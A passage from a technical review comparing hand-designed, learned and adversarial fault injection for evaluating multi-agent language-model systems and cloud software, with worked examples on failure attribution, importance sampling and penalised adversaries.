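Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Aegis* by training only on injected failures. They started with tasks that systems running on GPT-4o-mini had solved. One or more agents were then assigned failure modes from MAST, which another model injected by changing what an agent read or replacing what it wrote. The researchers kept only the runs that failed, which left 9,533 failures from six frameworks.

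They trained models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or by reinforcement learning. They scored them with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of accused agents that were at fault) and recall *R* (the share of faulty agents that the model accused):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table gives F1 for naming the faulty agents, as a percentage, before and after training.

| Model | Training | Injected failures | Natural failures (Who&When) |
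|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 27.6 → 60.0 | 40.9 → 43.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 27.6 → 35.4 | 40.9 → 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT | 35.8 → 76.5 | 49.9 → 51.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 35.8 → 49.7 | 49.9 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 21.3 → 64.8 | 27.8 → 45.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 21.3 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 50.9 |

Training on injected failures raised every score on natural failures. But for all three models, supervised fine-tuning did better on injected failures, while reinforcement learning did better on natural ones. Developers who tested only on injected failures would therefore choose the worse training method for finding the responsible agent in natural failures.

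For naming the type of error, however, SFT did better on natural failures with all three models, though all its scores on them were below 10%. The reference labels for the error types of these failures are also less certain, because a language model translated the experts' written explanations into MAST's failure modes.

Kong and colleagues found another sign that models were learning the peculiarities of the injected data. With more SFT, scores on injected failures kept rising, but scores on Who&When peaked after two passes through the training data and then fell. They chose two passes for their final models partly because of this result, so the SFT scores on Who&When may be slightly too high.

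### What differs between injected and natural failures

One difference is the number of faulty agents. In MacNet, one of the frameworks in Aegis, the plans targeted an average of 3.6 of the four agents. A model that always named all four as faulty would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 95%. Who&When labels only one agent as faulty in each run, so naming every agent would score badly there. This may explain some of the gap between the two sets of SFT scores.

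Aegis also spreads its errors fairly evenly over MAST's 14 failure modes. Information withholding makes up 6.9% of the injected errors but only 0.85% of MAST's labels, while step repetition makes up 6.5% of the injected errors and 15.7% of the labels. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.27, so roughly a quarter of the injected errors would have to change type to match MAST. An even mix is sensible for training because it gives the model enough examples of rare faults, but a score on this mix does not predict how well the model would do on the failures that MAST's researchers observed.

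Kong and colleagues argue that their injected failures are realistic because they resemble natural ones in meaning. They converted each run into a list of numbers representing its content and compared the averages. The injected runs were 0.398 away from one natural dataset and 0.521 from the other, while the two natural datasets were 0.490 apart. This comparison is not very informative, because the lists mostly reflect what a text is about. Two runs about museum opening hours would look similar even if one failed because of a wrong date and the other because of a broken tool.

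Three experts also labelled the errors in 100 injected runs. They agreed with the intended labels (kappa 0.81) almost as well as with one another (kappa 0.85). The injected errors were therefore recognisable as their intended types, but obvious textbook examples would also produce high agreement, so this result doesn't show that the injected errors resemble real ones.

Injected and natural failures also tend to come from different tasks. Aegis and the injected part of AgenTracer start with successful runs, so they contain only tasks that the agents could solve, whereas natural failures occur more often on tasks that agents find difficult. The same mismatch in context may have undermined Wu and colleagues' training. In the shop, it would mean injecting faults only into questions like the one about Norway, which the worker usually gets right.

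Both projects then discard injected faults that don't cause a failure. In Aegis, between 34% and 77% of the planned injections caused one, depending on the framework. Discarding the rest makes sense when the aim is to train a model to diagnose failures. But the remaining runs can't be used to estimate how much harm a typical fault does, because every one of them failed.

### When experts disagree about the cause

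A model may score low on natural failures because the logs lack the information needed to diagnose them, not because it has learned the wrong thing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be reliably diagnosed from the available logs. The logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. If the shop's log shows only that the worker answered "30", nobody can tell whether the tool returned a truncated list or the worker miscounted a full one.

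Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 natural failures from three systems. Its logs also contain the agents' inputs and information about how each system works. When the researchers hid this extra material from one diagnostic method, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent at fault and from 30% to 17% in identifying the faulty step.

TraceElephant also assigns blame differently. Suppose the worker sends a wrong count and the verifier lets it through. The Who&When definition makes the worker responsible, because correcting the count would have saved the run, while TraceElephant's makes the verifier responsible, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. A model trained on AgenTracer's labels could therefore give the answer it learned and be marked wrong on TraceElephant. A fair transfer test needs the same definition in training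 and testing.

Even with a fixed definition, experts may reasonably disagree. Before discussing their answers, TraceElephant's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows several perspectives on the same failure and includes the annotators' reasons.

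TraceElephant's failures can also help researchers decide where to inject faults. Agents that interact with the outside world, for instance by browsing websites or editing code, caused about half of the failures. Planners and coordinators caused 18% to 29%. In Magentic-One and the software-repair system SWE-Agent, most failures began early in the run. AgenTracer's published procedure instead injects faults at random steps.

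A fault's position matters because early faults can be much harder to trace. When Chen and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One failures by when they began, the diagnostic method found the right step in 8% of the earliest third and 52% of the latest third. Researchers who injected most of their faults late in the run would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids uncertain labels by returning to injected faults. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error and lets the system continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data to train a diagnostic model, *Who&When Pro* keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure. The dataset contains 12,326 failures from 15 frameworks, with a known agent, step and type of error for each. A label could still be wrong if the system sometimes fails from the same point without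 the error, and ruling this out would require repeating the continuation without it.

*Who&When Pro* doesn't test transfer to natural failures, but it could supply the training data for such a test. Researchers could train one model on its injected failures and another on natural failures labelled by AgenTracer's replay method, then compare them on natural failures from systems absent from both training sets. By varying the amount of training data, they could estimate how many injected failures improve accuracy as much as one natural failure. If the answer were five, developers could simply inject more failures. But if the model trained on injected failures stopped improving at a lower accuracy than the other model, adding more of the same faults would not help.

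## Hand-designed and learned fault models compared

The most direct comparison of hand-designed and learned faults used ordinary cloud software, not language-model agents. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) injected both kinds into OpenStack, an open-source platform for running virtual machines. They tested its Nova service, which manages the machines, and its Cinder service, which manages their storage volumes.

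### The OpenStack comparison

For the hand-designed faults, the researchers used *ProFIPy* (2020), a tool that changes source code according to rules, such as removing a function call. An earlier study of OpenStack, *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019), chose its rules to match the five types of bug it had found most often.

The learned faults came from two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which De Rosa and colleagues trained on *PyResBugs*. Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori (2025) collected this dataset of 5,007 bugs that had escaped testing in Python projects. Each entry pairs a faulty function with its corrected version, so a model can learn to turn correct code into faulty code. De Rosa's team then prompted the models to inject a single realistic fault into each OpenStack function and kept the first valid result from up to three attempts.

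Each of the 122 tests changed one function and ran the same tasks, such as starting a virtual machine, attaching a volume, and writing and reading data. The three injectors changed different sets of functions, so the fairest comparison uses the 37 functions that all three changed.

| Functions | Result | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 | The changed code ran | 34 | 36 | 37 |
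| | The system visibly failed | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| The 20 in Nova | The service crashed at start-up | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| | The failure was silent | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Here a silent failure means that OpenStack reported success but left something unusable, such as a volume that nobody could write to.

The learned faults caused about as many failures as the rule-based ones, but more crashes and fewer silent failures in Nova. De Rosa and colleagues suggest this is because the models often rewrote several lines, while a rule usually changed one expression and let the service keep running with bad data. In the full set of Nova tests, 26% of ProFIPy's faults affected another component without stopping the whole system, compared with 10% for DeepSeek and 14% for Qwen. The samples are small, and if both kinds of fault were equally likely to crash Nova, a gap as wide as one crash against six would still occur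 about one time in eleven.

The study has no baseline of failures from real OpenStack bugs, so it can't show which faults are more realistic. Building a baseline takes a lot of work. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* explains that reproducing a past bug means recreating the network layout, settings and hardware that triggered it. The crashes may be unrealistic, since the models were supposed to imitate bugs that escape testing, and the first test anyone ran would probably catch a bug that stops Nova from starting. But this doesn't show that the rules produced a realistic share of silent failures. Researchers could check by reproducing a sample of real Nova bugs, running the same tasks, and comparing the shares of crashes and silent failures. The results still might not carry over to agents, whose mistakes depend more on context.

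The choice of model also affected the type of failure. DeepSeek and Qwen had learned from the same bugs, but their changes to the same Nova function caused the same class of failure only 55% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because the researchers tested only one fault per model and function.

### How closely generated bugs resemble real ones

*Neural Fault Injection* (2024) proposed generating software faults from a tester's written description, but left the comparison with conventional tools for later. Researchers in mutation testing have since measured how closely generated bugs behave like real ones. A common measure is the Ochiai coefficient,

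|*A* ∩ *B*| / √(|*A*| × |*B*|)

where *A* is the set of tests that fail because of the injected bug and *B* is the set that fail because of the real one. If the injected bug fails four tests, the real one fails nine, and three tests are in both sets, the coefficient is 3/√36 = 0.5. *IBIR* (2020) used this measure to evaluate faults based on bug reports.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* to evaluate a generator called SMART. Given some code, SMART looks up similar cases among 130,000 real bugs and shows them to a language model. The researchers also trained the model on 13,760 artificial bugs that behaved like real ones. On 1,991 real Java bugs, the average coefficient was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of two earlier methods. For 93% of the real bugs, the tests that exposed the bug also caught SMART's imitations, up from 58%. Generated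 bugs can therefore be good enough for judging a set of tests even though they are typically only moderately similar to the real ones.

Both earlier methods also used language models. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) compared language-model methods with rule-based ones and found that language models produced more varied bugs that were closer to real ones, but also many programs that did not compile. This is better evidence for the realism of learned faults than the OpenStack study, though both studies concern program code.

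The shop's developers could calculate the same coefficient using questions instead of tests. They would compare the questions that fail when they change the worker's count with those that fail when the worker miscounts on its own. Agents vary between runs, so the developers would need to repeat each question to know which failures the fault caused.

### Why an adversary answers a different question

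A learned generator is trained to reproduce past faults, while a learned adversary is trained to find the faults that do the most damage. Suppose the shop's developers know how often each of three kinds of fault occurs and how often it leads to a wrong answer.

| Fault | Share of real faults | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool truncates the list | 70% | 20% |
| The worker misreads the date | 25% | 50% |
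| The worker counts orders from the wrong country | 5% | 90% |

If the developers inject the faults at their real frequencies, the expected failure rate is

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.31

or 31%. If they inject each fault equally often, it is (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.90)/3, or 53%. An adversary that can freely choose among the faults will always count orders from the wrong country, and the failure rate will be 90%.

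The 31% rate predicts how often users get a wrong answer after an ordinary fault. The 90% rate applies if an attacker controls the worker, because the attacker chooses the fault. Developers who use the wrong rate may fix the wrong problem. For example, with time for only one improvement, they could either cut the failure rate for truncated lists from 20% to 5% or cut the rate for wrong countries from 90% to 30%.

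| How the faults are chosen | Now | Better handling of truncated lists | Better handling of wrong countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 31% | 20.5% | 28% |
| Equal frequencies | 53% | 48% | 33% |
| Unrestricted adversary | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Handling truncated lists better helps ordinary users more, but the other two tests favour the work on wrong countries.

### Recovering the real failure rate

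If developers know the real shares, they can inject faults at other frequencies and correct the result afterwards, a method called importance sampling. They multiply each failure by

*w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the real share of fault *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share they injected. With 100 runs of each fault, the weights are 2.1, 0.75 and 0.15. The expected 20, 50 and 90 failures become 42, 37.5 and 13.5, which add up to 93 out of 300, or 31%.

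*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) combined this correction with an adversarial search for failures. The method is unbiased only if the search sometimes tries every fault that occurs in use and can cause a failure. For example, an adversary that only sends counts for the wrong country provides no information about truncated lists.

Trying the other faults occasionally isn't enough. Suppose an adversary chooses the wrong country 98% of the time and each of the other two faults 1% of the time. Over many experiments of 100 runs, the corrected average would still be 31%. But about half of the experiments would contain no failures from the other two faults and give an estimate of about 4.5%. A single failure from a truncated list has a weight of 70, so it would raise the estimate to about 75%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem "under-coverage" in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative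 Unalignment*.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to arithmetic questions generated from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. They found that a few values caused most mistakes. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes occurred when the question contained the fraction 2/7. Their program learned to sample such values more often, then corrected for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model calls than uniform sampling for the same precision. They also mixed in questions drawn at the original frequencies, which limits the weights. If the shop's developers drew half of their faults at real frequencies, no weight could exceed 2.

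Kim and colleagues knew the original frequencies exactly because they had built the questions, but developers who inject faults into agents have to estimate theirs.

### An adversary that pays for unlikely faults

Developers can also restrict the adversary by charging it for departing from the real distribution. It then chooses the shares *q*ᵢ to maximise

Σ *q*ᵢ*L*ᵢ − *β* Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

where *L*ᵢ is the chance that fault *i* leads to a wrong answer. The first sum is the expected failure rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the adversary uses the real shares and grows as it moves away from them. The number *β* sets the price of moving away.

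At the best choice, the adversary can't gain by moving a little probability from one fault to another. This means that *L*ᵢ − *β* log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) has the same value for every fault. If that value is *c*, then log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) = (*L*ᵢ − *c*)/*β*, and therefore

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(*L*ᵢ/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. The table works this out for *β* = 0.5.

| Fault | *p* | exp(*L*/*β*) | *p* × exp(*L*/*β*) | Adversary's share |
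|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated list | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.044 | 51.5% |
| Misread date | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.680 | 33.5% |
| Wrong country | 0.05 | 6.05 | 0.302 | 14.9% |

The expected failure rate is 0.515 × 0.20 + 0.335 × 0.50 + 0.149 × 0.90, or about 41%. With *β* = 2 it is 33%, and with *β* = 0.1 it is 86%. In *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, Zhang and Wang (2026) derive worst cases with the same exponential form for a more general problem.

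The 41% is the highest failure rate that any mix of these faults could produce without diverging further from the real mix, not a prediction of the failure rate in use. Developers might use it to see how the system would cope if harmful faults became somewhat more common, for example after a change in what users ask. They have to choose *β* themselves, so they should report results for several values.

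Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used a related idea in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to test a system that prevents aircraft collisions. They rewarded an adversary for causing a near collision and for doing so through likely events. Without the second reward, the failures it finds can be uninformative, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane when you have no time to react. Their adversary looks for the single most likely failure. In the shop, that failure would involve a truncated list, which leads to a wrong answer in 14% of faulty runs, compared with 4.5% for a wrong country.

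### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Both the correction and the penalty depend on *p*, and extra runs won't fix a mistake in it. One easy mistake is to estimate the shares from failed runs only. In the shop, truncated lists are 70% of the faults but cause 45% of the failures (0.14/0.31). Misread dates cause 40% and wrong countries 15%. If the developers used these failure shares as fault shares, they would predict a failure rate of 42% instead of 31%.

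A fault can also be missing from the logs entirely. A count for the wrong country may arrive with matching rows and trigger no alarm, so the developers might give this fault a share of zero. Rescaling the other two shares to add up to 100% gives a predicted failure rate of 28%. The penalised adversary would miss the fault too. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for a distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the original. The adversary would therefore never choose the wrong country, and its failure rate could not exceed 50% however small *β* was. An unrestricted adversary could still find the fault if the developers had given it a way to produce it.

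Realistic fault frequencies are hard to get. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in public projects, then used the results to set the frequencies of six hand-written faults, such as an error message or a wrong value. The injector was set to make about 71% of faults explicit errors and 91% permanent. The paper describes this as a stress test because people are more likely to report problems that persist and that others can reproduce.

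The faults agents received also differed from the planned mix. Permanent faults that replaced parts of a tool's reply with wrong values made up 12.5% of the plan but 28.9% of the faults delivered. A permanent fault affects every later call, and agents called tools more often when the replies were wrong but looked successful. Intermittent faults fell from 8.0% of the plan to 0.3% of those delivered. The injector had no rule for truncated replies, so it could not have produced the shop's original fault.

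The model itself can supply *p* for mistakes in an agent's own text, because it assigns a probability to everything it might write. Yang and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare output. They adjusted a copy of the model to produce the output more often, then corrected the results using both models' probabilities. For events rarer than one in ten million, using 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16, which is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

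The shop's developers could, in principle, use this method to estimate how often the worker writes a wrong count for a given question. They would still need a realistic sample of questions, because Yang and colleagues estimate the probability for one input at a time. The method is also untested on teams of agents.

### The case for each approach

The main argument for rules is control, because a developer can inject the same fault in the same place before and after a repair. A learned fault is just as repeatable once someone has saved it, but it is harder to reuse elsewhere. A rule such as "keep the first 30 rows" works on any list, whereas a saved rewrite of one message may make no sense in another. A developer who controls the rule may still not control the rest of the experiment, as the injector for tool faults shows.

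Learned generators can use context to produce specific faults that nobody had to think of in advance. In one OpenStack test, a model changed how the software handled an error while attaching a volume. OpenStack had already accepted the request, so the volume appeared to be attached but did not work. ProFIPy's rule for the same function only removed calls with "volume" in their names.

But a fault that fits its context may still be unrealistic. The OpenStack models sometimes made several changes at once, and the training data limits what they can learn. *PyResBugs* includes only bugs inside a single function and leaves out mistakes in configuration files, so a dataset built this way would exclude the shop's 30-row limit if it were set in such a file. For agents, even mistakes that match real ones word for word can be too easy to notice in the wrong context, as Wu and colleagues found with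 small models.

Adversaries can reveal severe weaknesses that are missing from both the rules and the logs, and they do not always need training. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) showed language models a program's tests and asked for a bug that would pass them. On one set of programming problems, 87.7% of the bugs passed those tests but failed a larger hidden set. The rate was 12.2% when the models could not see the tests and 4.4% for a rule-based tool. The shop's developers could similarly describe the verifier's checks to a model and ask for a wrong count that would pass.

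But Kiele and colleagues measured how well the bugs escaped the tests, not how often programmers write such bugs. Trained adversaries also tend to repeat a few tricks, so when a search finds nothing new, the adversary may just have stopped exploring.

| Approach | Where the effort goes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Recognising, defining and programming each fault | Faults that nobody anticipated |
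| Learned generator | Collecting past faults, training, and rejecting unusable output | Faults that are missing from the training data |
| Adversary | Running the whole system many times | Common faults that do moderate harm |

Rules are usually the cheapest to run. Kiele and colleagues found them cheapest overall, although showing a language model the tests lowered its cost per useful bug. But realistic rules take work to prepare. Classifying the discussions for the tool-fault injector cost about $800 in model calls, and two researchers checked a sample of 117 by hand. A team of six spent six months on the written descriptions in *PyResBugs*, although De Rosa and colleagues trained their models on the code alone. An adversary needs little data about past faults but many runs. In Tava's experiment, twelve rounds of training used about 37,000 attempted attacks on a single model. In a multi-agent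 system, every attempt would require a complete run.

### A combined procedure

De Rosa and colleagues suggest using language models to discover faults and turning the useful ones into rules. Developers of a multi-agent system could extend this into six steps:

1. Examine a random sample of real runs, including apparently successful ones, and estimate how common each fault is. Set some of these runs aside for the last step.
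2. Write rules for the faults that are well understood. Inject them at the estimated frequencies and compare the results with repeated clean runs.
3. Use a learned generator to vary the content and context of the faults. Check that each one makes only the intended change and takes effect, but keep those that do no harm.
4. Run a penalised adversary to see how the system copes with a worse mix of known faults, then an unrestricted one to look for new faults.
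5. Reduce each new fault to the smallest change that still causes the failure, save it as a rule, and look for it in the real runs.
6. Compare the predicted failure rate with the rate in the runs set aside at the start, and check whether those runs contain faults that the rules do not cover.

The fifth step helps developers decide whether to repair a fault that an adversary has found. If the fault matches none of 300 real faults, it probably accounts for less than 1% of real faults, at a 95% confidence limit. Even if it causes a wrong answer 90% of the time, it would raise the shop's 31% wrong-answer rate by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Developers might leave it unrepaired if it could only happen by accident, but not if an attacker could cause it.

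The developers should also allow for faults they can't classify. If 10% of the real faults fit none of the three kinds, the expected failure rate ranges from 28%, if none of those faults leads to a wrong answer, to 38%, if all of them do. Injecting more faults of the three known kinds would not narrow that range, but examining the unclassified ones could.
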